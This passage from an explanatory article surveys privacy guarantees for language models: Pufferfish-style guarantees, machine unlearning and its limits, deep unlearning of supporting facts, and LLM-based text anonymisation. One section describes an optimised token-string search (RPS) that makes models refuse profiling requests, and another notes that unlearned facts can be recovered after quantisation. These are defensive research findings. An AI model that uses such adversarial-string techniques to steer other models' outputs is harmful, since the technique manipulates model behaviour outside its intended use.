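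A developer could use this approach and treat everything on the open web as public. The guarantee would be consistent, but it would assume an observer who has already read the web and drawn every conclusion from it. No human has done this, though a model brings people closer to that position.

Language models also weaken guarantees for other kinds of release. A publisher who removes names from interviews may assume that readers will not recognise a project from a vague description. Lermen and colleagues' test on redacted interviews shows that this assumption is no longer safe when a reader has an AI agent with web search.

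### Where the assumptions can hold

These guarantees work better when someone holds a complete dataset, can name the secret, and can estimate how the rest of the data depends on it. Song and colleagues give the example of a person who wears an activity tracker for a week. The data holder wants to publish how much time the person spent walking, running and sitting, without revealing what they were doing at 10:30 on 4 January. Adding only enough noise to hide one reading would not protect that secret, because people usually continue an activity over several readings. Adding enough to hide the whole week would make the totals useless. But the activity at 10:30 has less influence on readings further from that time, so the data holder needs only enough noise to cover the nearby readings, plus a little more for the rest.

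Bai and colleagues tested this idea on check-ins from the location app Foursquare. The secret was the kind of place where a user checked in, and the published result was the three most visited kinds of place in each country. The prior described how users typically move from one kind of place to another. At ε = 1, which lets the odds between two kinds of place change by a factor of up to 2.7, their method identified the most visited kind correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the earlier method of Song and colleagues. When Bai and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 20% in the prior's probabilities, their accuracy fell only to 81.8%.

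The researchers estimated the prior from 400 days of check-ins and tested the method on the next 100, so they had good reason to think the prior fitted typical users. But it may not match the beliefs of a colleague who knows that one user always goes from the gym to the same bar. For that colleague, the check-ins are more closely related than they are under the prior, so the actual guarantee is weaker.

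A company that fine-tunes a language model on customers' messages could make a similar promise. It would treat the original model as public and limit how much fine-tuning could change anyone's beliefs about one customer. To do so, it would need a credible estimate of how much customers' messages reveal about each other, which is harder to get for conversations than for check-ins.

The protected data can be as small as a few words in a prompt. *DP-Fusion* (2025) limits how much marked tokens in a document can affect a model's output, whatever the observer knows, but it doesn't cover unmarked tokens. A commuter who marks a street name but not the phrase "hook turn" still reveals the city.

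## What unlearning removes and what can still be deduced

Developers must choose differential privacy or a Pufferfish guarantee before they release anything. Machine unlearning is meant to remove someone's data from a model that already exists, at that person's request. Much of the interest in it comes from laws that let people demand the erasure of their personal data. Each request has a forget set, the training data or facts that the developer should remove. A forget set can include the page with the woman's address but not the Melbourne commuter's city, because the model infers the city.

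### Matching a retrained model

The simplest way to unlearn a page is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Doing this for every request would cost far too much for a large language model, so researchers look for cheaper procedures with the same result. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang proposed this standard in 2015, and *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) states it formally. Let D be the training data, F the forget set and D − F the data that remain. A is the training algorithm and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

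Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D − F) ∈ S]

The definition compares probabilities because chance affects training, so even two runs on the same data can produce different models.

Exact unlearning is easy for simple calculations. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a published total, from which the data holder can subtract one person's number. No method that simple works for a language model, because training spreads each page's effect over billions of weights. A developer can prepare for deletions, for example by training separate models on separate slices of the data and combining their answers. Each deletion request then affects only one slice. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that such methods need a special training process from the start, so they cannot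 help with existing models.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference from the retrained model:

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D − F) ∈ S] + δ

The same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. The procedure in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), for example, adjusts the existing model's weights in a few small steps, which provably brings them close to the best weights for the remaining data. Proofs like this mostly cover simpler programs, such as image classifiers. For language models, developers usually rely on methods with no proof and test the result by asking the model questions.

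Both definitions use the retrained model as the standard, and so does the counterfactual test that separates memorised facts from inferred ones. A fact counts as inferred if the retrained model can still output it, so an exactly unlearned model can output it just as often. Suppose a model retrained without any of the commuter's posts is given the hook-turn comment and outputs "Melbourne" 91 times out of 100. A procedure that stopped the original model from giving this answer would fail the test for exact unlearning, because the original model would no longer match the retrained one.

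If a person is absent from the training data, the forget set F is empty, so D − F equals D and the developer can fulfil the request perfectly by doing nothing. The invented people in SynthPAI are an example, since GPT-4 had no records of them to unlearn.

A model may still reveal information about a person after their records are removed from its training data. Bogen and colleagues imagine a developer who retrains a model without one person's data but keeps the data of many similar people. A user then gives the model the person's address and demographic details and asks about their health. The model can combine these details with what it learned from the others, and may reveal the person's health status.

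### Why a private model needs little unlearning

If the forget set F contains a single record, (ε, δ)-differential privacy already limits the effect of removing it:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D − F) ∈ S] + δ

This is the inequality for approximate unlearning when the procedure U returns the model unchanged. A developer whose ε is small enough can therefore meet the approximate standard without changing the model. Cohen and colleagues describe a data holder who publishes one differentially private result and then ignores every deletion request.

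The argument weakens as deletion requests accumulate. At ε = 0.1, removing 100 records can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. A developer who expects many requests needs a much smaller ε or has to retrain from time to time. The records also remain on the developer's server, and *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that private training doesn't protect them if someone breaks in.

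Using differential privacy and unlearning together gives no extra protection against inference, because each is defined by comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it, and both models have learned where drivers make hook turns.

Unlearning also does not limit what an observer can learn by comparing the model before a deletion with the model after it, because the retraining standard applies to one model at a time. Differential privacy can provide this protection across several releases. If Alice removes her number from a published total, an observer can subtract the new total from the old one to recover it, much as subtraction exposed Jessie's record in the exact count.

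A deletion can even expose somebody who did not ask for one. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the median, the middle value of an ordered list. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars a year, and a data holder publishes the median, 40. Alice, who earns 60, asks for deletion. Four values remain, and if the data holder takes the lower of the two middle ones as the new median, it publishes 30, which is another person's exact income.

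Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that an algorithm can solve once with differential privacy, but where exact unlearning lets an attacker reconstruct almost the whole dataset. The attacker controls a small number of records and asks for their deletion one by one. Each new result depends on the remaining people's records in a different way, so each deletion gives the attacker more information about them. The task is artificial, and nobody has shown that a language model leaks data like this, but the construction proves that the retraining standard permits such leaks. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) explains that privacy depends on what the outputs reveal, which isn't limited by requiring them to match a retrained model's.

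### Removing data and suppressing outputs

People use "unlearning" for two aims, which Bogen and colleagues call removal and suppression. Removal takes chosen data out of the training set so that it cannot affect the model. Suppression makes a model less likely to produce certain outputs, whatever it learned in training. A developer can suppress an output by training the model further or by adding a filter that blocks it.

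Removal applies to what Bogen and colleagues call observed information, text that was in the training data. The model can also derive latent information that no document contains. In their example, a model concludes that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday because he is going to a party at Susan's house and Susan lives in Philadelphia. A developer who searches the training data for a sentence about Carlos in Philadelphia will find nothing to delete.

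It is therefore hard to decide what belongs in a forget set. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Deleting those photographs might prevent this, but the next step might be to delete pictures of other cartoon mice. Bogen and colleagues warn that a narrow forget set can leave the output possible, while a broad one destroys knowledge that nobody wanted to remove.

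Most methods described as unlearning for language models suppress outputs and may leave much of the underlying knowledge in place. The simplest is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the data to be forgotten to make the unwanted answers less probable. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, applied gradient ascent to Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, and then stored its weights with fewer digits, a common way to save memory. This brought back 86% of the seemingly forgotten answers to direct questions. Rounding adds no information, so those facts must still have been in the model.

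Removal does help when a system has saved its inferences. If a company's software infers that a customer has diabetes and writes this into her profile, the company can delete that entry. But the model can make the same inference the next time it processes her shopping list. Bogen and colleagues therefore suggest deleting stored inferences and using output suppression to address the model's ability to make them again.

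### Forgetting the facts behind a fact

If a model can deduce a deleted fact from other facts, a developer could delete some of those as well. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call this deep unlearning. Their example is an invented family, the mother Camila Flores, the father Xavier Ross and their child Wyatt Ross. Suppose a model knows only these five facts about them:

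1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Camila's husband is Xavier.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Xavier's wife is Camila.
5. Xavier's child is Wyatt.

An observer who questions the model also knows three rules:

- If X's husband is Z, and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y.
- If Z's wife is X, then X's husband is Z.
- If Z is a man and Z's child is Y, then Y's father is Z.

Camila asks the developer to delete fact 1. The observer can still deduce it from facts 2 and 3 with the first rule. Deleting fact 3 as well does not help, because the third rule recovers fact 3 from fact 5. Deleting facts 1, 3 and 5 blocks the deduction and leaves only the fact that Camila and Xavier are married in the model. Deleting facts 1, 2 and 4 also blocks it, and the model retains the fact that Xavier is Wyatt's father but not that Xavier has a wife.

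In symbols, let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts that the developer removed and R the rules. Write Ω(K − U, R) for everything that someone can deduce from the remaining facts. The developer has deeply unlearned a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K − U, R)

A set of deletions is minimal if restoring any one fact in it would make the deduction possible again. Both sets of three in the example are minimal. Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts in their dataset, and some facts required more than ten deletions.

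Deep unlearning can conflict with exact unlearning. Suppose the forget set is one document that contains only fact 1. A model retrained without this document still learns facts 2 to 5, so exact unlearning has to preserve them and the deduction they allow. Deep unlearning, however, has to remove facts that came from other documents, which may be about people who never requested deletion.

### Testing deep unlearning

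Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 other facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, along with 48 rules of the kind above. They taught these facts to four language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They then used four unlearning methods to remove one family relationship at a time, repeating this for 55 relationships.

Each attempt gets two scores, recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows. In the example, removing facts 1 and 3 gives a recall of two thirds because one minimal set contains both of them and one other fact. An ideal method would score 1 on both.

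No method reached 0.8 on both scores with any of the models. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. When it had forgotten one relationship with a recall of at least 0.8, the model kept on average only 77% of the other facts it had learned about the 100 people. Most of the lost facts were closely related to the one being removed. With gradient ascent, the two larger models kept more than 80% of the birthplaces, jobs and birth years but only about 60% of the family relationships.

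Even these figures are generous. If a method has removed less than a whole minimal set, the remaining facts still allow the deduction. A recall of 0.8 therefore means that the method has done most of the work but that the observer can still learn who Camila's child is. (Wu and colleagues could not search every minimal set, so some recall scores may be slightly too low.)

The test also treats rules as certain, although the first rule fails if Camila is Wyatt's stepmother. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) allowed for uncertain links and used real facts. From a large public database built partly on Wikipedia, they chose 200 facts that Llama 3 had learned and 200 that Qwen 2.5, a model of similar size, had learned. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts and recorded its confidence in each answer. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from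 0 to 5 how well the related facts supported the deleted one.

Wei and colleagues turned the ratings into an effectiveness score:

effectiveness = average of (rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before

A score of 1 means the judge could no longer infer any of the deleted facts, and 0 means unlearning had achieved nothing. The usual kind of test considers only the model's confidence in the deleted fact itself. Taking related facts into account lowered the score by at least 20% in most cases, and by more than 30% in over half of them.

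In one case, unlearning appeared to have removed from a model the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The model still associated the firm with Brookfield Office Properties and identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two. They make it likely but do not prove it, since a firm can work for a property company without designing all its buildings.

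Methods that scored well on forgetting often destroyed much of the surrounding knowledge. One method reached an effectiveness of 0.904 on Llama, but the model then kept its original answers to only 17.5% of questions about neighbouring facts. Another method struck a much better balance, with an effectiveness of 0.585 and 93.6% of neighbouring answers unchanged. With the same type of training, that second method's effectiveness was only 0.004 on Qwen, so a developer could not have relied on the 0.585 result.

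The judge was a language model, so it could have used its own knowledge instead of the facts it received. Wei and colleagues read its explanations for 50 facts and found no case where it had. Its ratings also correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students. Some disagreements arose because the students missed connections among 50 to 100 related facts, and others because the judge missed a deduction with several steps.

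### Other routes to the same answer

A model can pass these tests even when there is still another way to reach the fact. In August 2026, Qian and colleagues tested six kinds of deduction with six unlearning methods and three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The questions covered real-world facts and the Harry Potter novels. Some required a chain of steps, such as from a person to their country to its continent. Others required the model to eliminate wrong answers, recognise a person under another name, or reason backwards from a false conclusion.

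Qian and colleagues measured forgetting as the percentage of previously correct answers that became wrong. One method made Llama 3.1 forget 59% on direct questions and 64% on chains, but only 28% on backward reasoning and 35% on elimination. Another method made Llama answer some kinds of question more accurately than before. A developer who tested only direct questions and chains, as most earlier studies did, would have overestimated both methods. *GONE* (2026) also tests chains of two and three steps. It checks for damage by asking about unrelated kinds of facts, so it may miss damage to facts closely related to the target.

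A correct answer to an indirect question does not always reveal the deleted fact. A model may lose the fact that a man was French but retain the fact that he was European. It can then correctly name his continent without revealing his country. A model can also guess an answer by elimination when few candidates remain. These results are better evidence of uneven forgetting across questions than of how much an observer could recover.

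The methods also differed in how much they impaired reasoning. On real-world facts, the method that removed the most from Llama reduced the model's correct answers by 93% but halved its score on a general reasoning test. Another method left the reasoning score almost unchanged but removed little. Qian and colleagues found no method that combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and intact reasoning. Their benchmark covers general facts, and they leave privacy-related memorisation to other studies.

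### Cutting the paths

One way to limit the damage is to delete as few supporting facts as possible. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, published a method for this in September 2026. It has three steps:

1. **Search.** Ask the model about the people or things in the target fact, then about whatever it connects with them, to find paths of facts that lead from one to the other. A tool that reads the model's internal activity suggests further connections that its answers leave out.
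2. **Select.** Use a language model to discard the paths that do not support the target, and keep only facts that the model knows with enough confidence.
3. **Sever.** Choose the cheapest set of facts that breaks every remaining path, and unlearn it together with the target.

The last step is to solve a minimum cut problem, a standard problem in network mathematics. The method weights each fact by the model's confidence in it, so it tends to delete facts with lower confidence.

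In the paper's Harry Potter example, the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. One path to this fact runs through their father, Arthur, and another through their mother, Molly. The confidences here are invented: 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.95 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts would remove a total confidence of 3.15. The smallest deletion that blocks both paths removes Ginny's link to each parent, a total of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, so hiding that she is Ron's sister requires removing the facts about who her parents are.

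Wang and colleagues tested two recent models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. For each, they chose the 100 Harry Potter facts with the most supporting paths. They measured how much the model's confidence in those paths fell, scoring each path by the fact the model was least confident in, because a deduction needs every fact on its path. They also checked how many answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The table shows the results for one of the five unlearning methods they tried. Higher is better in every column.

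| Facts deleted | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: neighbouring answers kept | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: neighbouring answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 0.39 | 93% |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 89% | 0.58 | 84% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% | 1.00 | 20% |

The minimum cut is better than deleting everything around the target. On Qwen, it achieved most of the forgetting with a small part of the damage, but on Gemma it blocked much less. The forgetting score is also an average over paths, while an observer needs only one working path to deduce the target. If the method completely cuts nine of a target's ten paths, the target scores 0.9 but can still be deduced.

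The measure of damage is also incomplete. The test leaves every fact on a supporting path out of the neighbouring facts it checks, so the method is not penalised if the model forgets who Ginny's parents are. The 89% for Qwen reflects only unintended damage.

The method can cut only the paths it finds. Without a reference graph of the novels, the search found 1,376 valid paths in Gemma, while a search of the graph produced 2,794 that Gemma knew. Results also got worse as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across the five methods fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed more paths for the additional targets. A developer with thousands of deletion requests would face this problem on a much larger scale.

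### Rebuilding a forgotten concept

A user can also put back what the developer removed. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "ununlearning". Language models can use information in a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. A user can therefore reintroduce a forgotten concept by describing it in terms of things the model still knows.

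Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that knows six basic features and three animals:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
- A zebra is big and striped, and gallops.

Suppose a developer removes every mention of tigers from a model. The word is gone, but "cat", "big" and "striped" remain because they have other uses. If a user types that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove one of those three words too, but without "striped" the model could no longer describe a zebra.

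Exact unlearning does not solve the problem, because even a model that has never seen the word "tiger" can follow the user's definition. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers. They limit the argument to dangerous or forbidden knowledge, such as how to make a bomb, and explicitly exclude unlearning for privacy.

For a memorised personal fact, the exclusion makes sense. Someone who types the woman's address into the prompt already has it, so the model reveals nothing by repeating it. Inferred facts are different because the user supplies only the clues. Someone who pastes in the commuter's comment does not know the city and learns it from the answer. Bogen and colleagues themselves connect their example of the inferred health status to ununlearning.

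### What forgetting the commuter would require

Suppose the commuter asks a developer to make a model forget that they live in Melbourne. Changing the training data can't remove the comment, because it arrives in the prompt, so the developer can only remove what the model knows about hook turns.

Hiding that Ginny is Ron's sister requires removing a few facts about one family from the model. Hiding the commuter's city would require removing an ordinary fact about traffic, which would then be unavailable to every user. That fact supports the same conclusion about everyone else who mentions hook turns, so one person's request would change what the model can tell thousands of other people and what it can infer about them. Similarly, protecting the writer who remembers the 1969 moon landing from first grade would require removing either the date of the landing or the age at which American children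 start school.

Even this removal might fail. A user could paste an article about hook turns into the prompt, just as the user in Shumailov and colleagues' example defines a tiger for the model. A model with web search could also look the term up.

The deduction in the family example fails if any one of its facts is missing, but evidence about a person usually adds up gradually. Suppose the commuter never mentions hook turns but gives five weaker hints, perhaps about trams, football and the weather. Each is four times as likely to come from someone in Melbourne as from someone elsewhere, and they are otherwise unrelated. By Bayes' rule, together they multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99. This raises the probability from 1% to about 91%, as the hook turn did. If the developer removes the knowledge behind one of the hints, the probability is still about 72%.

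Searching for paths would not solve this, because Wang and colleagues' method starts from a named target and looks for facts inside the model that lead to it. The developer would instead have to predict which remarks a stranger might make, then remove whatever gives those remarks their meaning. Almost any regularity about places, ages, jobs or language could matter.

### Where severing can work

Deep unlearning is more likely to work when the supporting facts form a small, closed set. Suppose the developer has deleted the page with the woman's address, but one local newsletter gives her husband's address and another mentions that the couple live together. A model that learned both facts can still deduce her address. The developer can remove one of these facts, which few other users will need. Similarly, a company that has fine-tuned a model on its staff records can check which of those records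 reveal a deleted detail.

The results on Qwen support this use. A cut through a fairly well-mapped set of facts weakened most of the paths and left 89% of the neighbouring answers unchanged. The experiment by Wu and colleagues gives reason for caution, because models lost more than a fifth of the other facts when forgetting a single relationship, even within a closed set of 100 people. Their models were smaller and their methods older, and they did not choose which supporting facts to delete, so better methods may reduce that loss further.

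A closed set can also contain facts about other people. The husband may want the model to know his address, perhaps because he runs a business from home. The developer then has to choose between his interest and his wife's, and removing fewer facts will not avoid the choice if every way of deducing her address depends on facts about him.

Deleting the right records can protect a house number or phone number, because it can hardly be inferred from anything except other records. But a model with general knowledge can often infer a person's age, home city or religion from how they write and what they mention. If the woman posts on a forum, the model may still infer which city she lives in even after the developer removes every record of her address.

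## Rewriting text before a model reads it

A woman whose forum posts reveal her city can rewrite them to remove the clues. This can protect people even if no model has trained on their data, as with the commuter who mentioned a hook turn. It is hard to find and remove every clue without spoiling the text.

### Why removing names and places is not enough

Commercial anonymisers search a text for certain types of words, such as names, addresses and dates, and mask them. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used one of these tools, Microsoft's Azure Language Service, to mask the Reddit comments from their profiling study, then gave the masked comments to GPT-4. They set the tool to mask locations, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers, currencies and references to people, including words such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location with 55% accuracy, down from about 86% on the unmasked comments.

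The table shows GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, by how hard human readers had found each label. It covers location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty | Original comments | Masked comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2 | 61.5 |

Masking worked best at level 1, where writers had mostly stated the fact outright, and generally worked less well as the clues became subtler. Level 4 is an exception because those cases often depend on a name the tool can mask, such as that of a local event. The level 5 figures correspond to nine and eight right answers out of 13, so they add little evidence.

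*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a comment that hints at where its writer lived but contains no place name for an anonymiser to mask. The writer finds the "left shark thing" hilarious and recalls walking over to see it live after final exams. The phrase refers to the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so a reader who knows this can infer where the writer lived.

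### How well people find the clues

People might do better than a masking tool because they understand what they have written. *Beyond PII* tested this with 240 adults in the United States. Each participant read four short comments from SynthPAI, the dataset of invented users, and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Each comment revealed one attribute. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. Frequent chatbot users did no better than the rest.

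The researchers then told the participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites stopped a model from inferring the attribute. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% after one simple prompt. Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details, succeeded with 24% when it replaced them with placeholders and 12% when it made them more general. Rescriber's percentages exclude the comments in which it detected nothing.

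A fictional taxi driver wrote that after he turned 30, "folks respected me driving them around more". A participant changed the end to "when I gave them rides", which still hinted at his job, while ChatGPT removed the reference to driving. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the Residenz, a palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented this by also changing the monarch to a man and removing the description of the halls as ornate.

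In a sample of 124 rewrites, participants most often reworded the text without changing its content, which worked 37% of the time. Deleting the clue worked 63% of the time, and replacing it with something more general worked 67% of the time. The researchers picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for this sample, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies. Participants were editing a stranger's invented comments, and people may take more care over their own.

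### A loop of guessing and rewriting

A language model that can profile a writer can also report which words it relied on. In their 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues used this ability in a method called adversarial anonymisation, which involves two models:

1. **Guess.** The first model reads the text, infers as many of the chosen attributes as it can and explains each guess.
2. **Rewrite.** The second model reads the text and the explanations, then removes the clues or makes them more general. It has instructions not to invent anything.
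3. **Repeat.** The first model tries again on the new text. The loop ends when it can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, if tᵢ is the text in round i and Aᵢ the set of guesses with their explanations, then

Aᵢ = guess(tᵢ) and tᵢ₊₁ = rewrite(tᵢ, Aᵢ)

In one example, the head of a school in Cape Town praises Belgian beer, says "yebo" and imagines drinking one in the coastal wind. Azure masked "Belgian", "afternoon" and "principal" but left "yebo", which is Zulu for "yes", and GPT-4 guessed South Africa all three times. The loop changed "yebo" to "indeed" and removed the mention of the coast. GPT-4 then guessed the United States, Canada and Australia.

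The main test used 426 short Reddit profiles from the 2023 study. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the labels from the original text, 66.3% after Azure's masking, and 41.6% after five rounds of the loop, with GPT-4 both guessing the labels and rewriting the text. Seeing the guesses made the rewriting more effective. When GPT-4 rewrote the text five times without them, accuracy ended about ten points higher than with the loop.

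The loop hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 still inferred 46.1% of the countries but only 1.3% of the cities, compared with 59.2% and 24.6% after Azure's masking. Inferring a city often depends on a few specific references, whereas the vocabulary and subject matter of the whole text may suggest a country.

Some of the remaining correct guesses rely on stereotypes. If someone writes about which shade of lipstick to wear, a model will probably guess that the writer is a woman, even after the loop has removed every direct sign of gender. The rewriter could prevent this only by changing the subject. Staab and colleagues leave open whether such a text counts as anonymous, but they found GPT-4 was less certain of the guesses it still got right.

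Fifty people rated samples of the rewritten comments as much more readable than Azure's, with an average of 0.89 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten comments still lost some meaning, and ratings for preserved meaning on the same scale fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

These figures were measured against particular models. Scores from Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama model tested stayed close to GPT-4's for four rounds, but after the fifth, GPT-4's score overstated the protection by about four points. Weaker models missed much of what GPT-4 could infer, so a writer who checks a text with a small model may think it safer than it is. Staab and colleagues say the method guarantees nothing against a more capable model or an observer with extra background knowledge. This matters because a posted comment can stay online for years while models improve.

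The profiles in this test were at most about 700 words. People who have posted for years would have far more to rewrite, because clues removed from one post often remain in others, as happened in the deletion test by Khan and colleagues.

Later methods keep the basic idea but change how models carry it out. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to rewrite the text, infer attributes from it and judge how much of the original meaning remains. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) removes only the personal clues that the user's purpose does not require. This keeps the text more useful but limits the protection, since someone who asks how to make a hook turn safely has to mention the hook turn, even though it hints at where they live.

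### Adding text that makes a model decline

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combine two quite different defences under the name TRACE-RPS. TRACE removes clues using the same loop as Staab and colleagues, but gives the rewriter more information about which words are revealing. It finds the most revealing words using an open model's attention scores, which show how heavily the model weighs each word. The guessing model also explains its reasoning step by step and quotes the words behind each step.

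RPS leaves the writer's words alone and adds a short string of tokens, usually at the end. A program searches for a string that makes a model answer a profiling request with a refusal such as "I cannot". For each candidate string s, it computes

J(s) = log p(first token is "I") + 5 × log p(second token is "cannot" or "apologize", given "I")

The program replaces a few tokens at random, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats this up to 10,000 times in each of two stages. The search needs the model's exact token probabilities, so Yan and colleagues ran it only on open models. They used TRACE alone for GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

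The table shows how often each model's first guess was right, in percent, on 525 invented examples. GPT-4o did the rewriting for TRACE.

| Model making the guess | Original text | TRACE | RPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 53.7 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57.1 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 49.7 | 18.1 | 6.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 26.7 | not tested | not tested |
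| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4 | 23.8 | not tested | not tested |

The headline result, a fall from around 50% to below 5%, therefore applies to the open models and comes mostly from the refusals. It also depends on counting every refusal as a failure for the attacker. If the attacker guesses at random whenever the model refuses, the attacker's success rate against the combined defence is about 14%.

TRACE protected these examples from GPT-4o no better than the original loop, which left the model's accuracy at 25.7%. On SynthPAI, TRACE did better, leaving accuracy at 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the original loop. The protection also varied by attribute. In tests with a larger Llama 2 model, TRACE cut accuracy on location from 73.6% to 6.9%, but on income only from 51.3% to 41.3%. Income has few possible answers, so a model can often guess it from weak evidence.

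An added string works only on models that respond to it, while removing a clue can help against any reader. Yan and colleagues searched for one string that worked on three Llama models, then tried it on two newer Llama models, whose accuracy fell to 6.9% and 0%. But Qwen 2.5, from a different family, tended to name an attribute even after it had begun to refuse, so the researchers had to search for strings that led it to a wrong answer instead.

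An attacker can also try to remove the string. When GPT-4o first cleaned odd-looking text out of the comments, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 23.6% for Llama 2 and from 0% to 33.9% for Llama 3.1. Cutting characters off the end raised it to 27.4% for Llama 2 but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1. These scores are still well below those for undefended text. But RPS on its own leaves every clue in place, so a human reader who ignores the string learns as much as before. Its effect was measured on particular models, and a writer cannot know which model somebody will use.

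### Hiding a fact or suggesting a wrong one

The strings for Qwen make the model name a false attribute, for example "male" for a woman. This counts as a success if the only measure is the model's accuracy. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Sanitization or Deception?*, argue that misleading the model is different from achieving privacy. In their example, a user writes about being blessed with a "first baby child", which suggests an age between 25 and 30. Removing the phrase leaves a model unsure of the user's age, while changing the sentence to mention a child born during the user's senior mid-term exams makes the model confident that the user is about 21.

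A model's confident error about a writer can harm the writer, since an advertiser or employer may act on it. The deception may also be reversible if the attribute has only two values, because an observer who knows that a tool makes women look male and men look female can swap the model's answers back.

To distinguish the two outcomes, Paudel and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence on SynthPAI. They compared each with what a model could guess from the topic of the conversation alone:

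accuracy score = average over topics of [H∞(attribute | topic) + log₂(accuracy)]

H∞ is the min-entropy from Dwork and Naor's theorem. Here it measures the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows only the topic. A score of 0 means the model guessed no more accurately from the text than it would have from the topic alone. A score of 1 means it was twice as accurate, and −1 means it was half as accurate. The confidence score replaces accuracy with the model's stated confidence in its guesses. The table gives both scores for gender, with Meta's Llama 3.3 rewriting the text and making the guesses.

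| Text | Accuracy score | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Rewritten to hide gender | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Rewritten to mislead | −0.89 | 0.23 |

The instruction to hide gender reduced both scores almost to the level of the topic alone. The instruction to mislead made the guessing model wrong far more often but left it nearly as confident as before. Results were broadly the same when GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, while a smaller DeepSeek model was less able to mislead. Paudel and colleagues warn that rewriting sometimes deceives by accident, but in their results confident errors came mainly from the instruction to mislead. They used only one guessing model, and a model's stated confidence may not reflect how certain it is.

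Their rewriter also worked from a single prompt, which told it to play both roles and check its own drafts. With this prompt, it protected the text about as well as the loop by Staab and colleagues and used about a fifth as many tokens.

### A proof about marked words

All the results so far depend on which model does the guessing. *DP-Fusion* instead adapts differential privacy to the text in a prompt and proves a limit that holds for any observer. It suits a hospital or court that wants a model to paraphrase a document without revealing certain details. Somebody first marks the sensitive words, in groups such as names and dates. The model then calculates its next-token probabilities twice, once from the document with a group of marked words and once from the document with all marked words blanked out. The method mixes the two:

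p(next token) = λ × p(with the marked words) + (1 − λ) × p(without them)

At λ = 0 the marked words have no effect on the output. For each token, the method chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of the probabilities computed without the marked words. If there are several groups of marked words, it chooses a λ for each group and averages the resulting mixtures. It then draws a token, adds it to the paraphrase and repeats the process for the next token.

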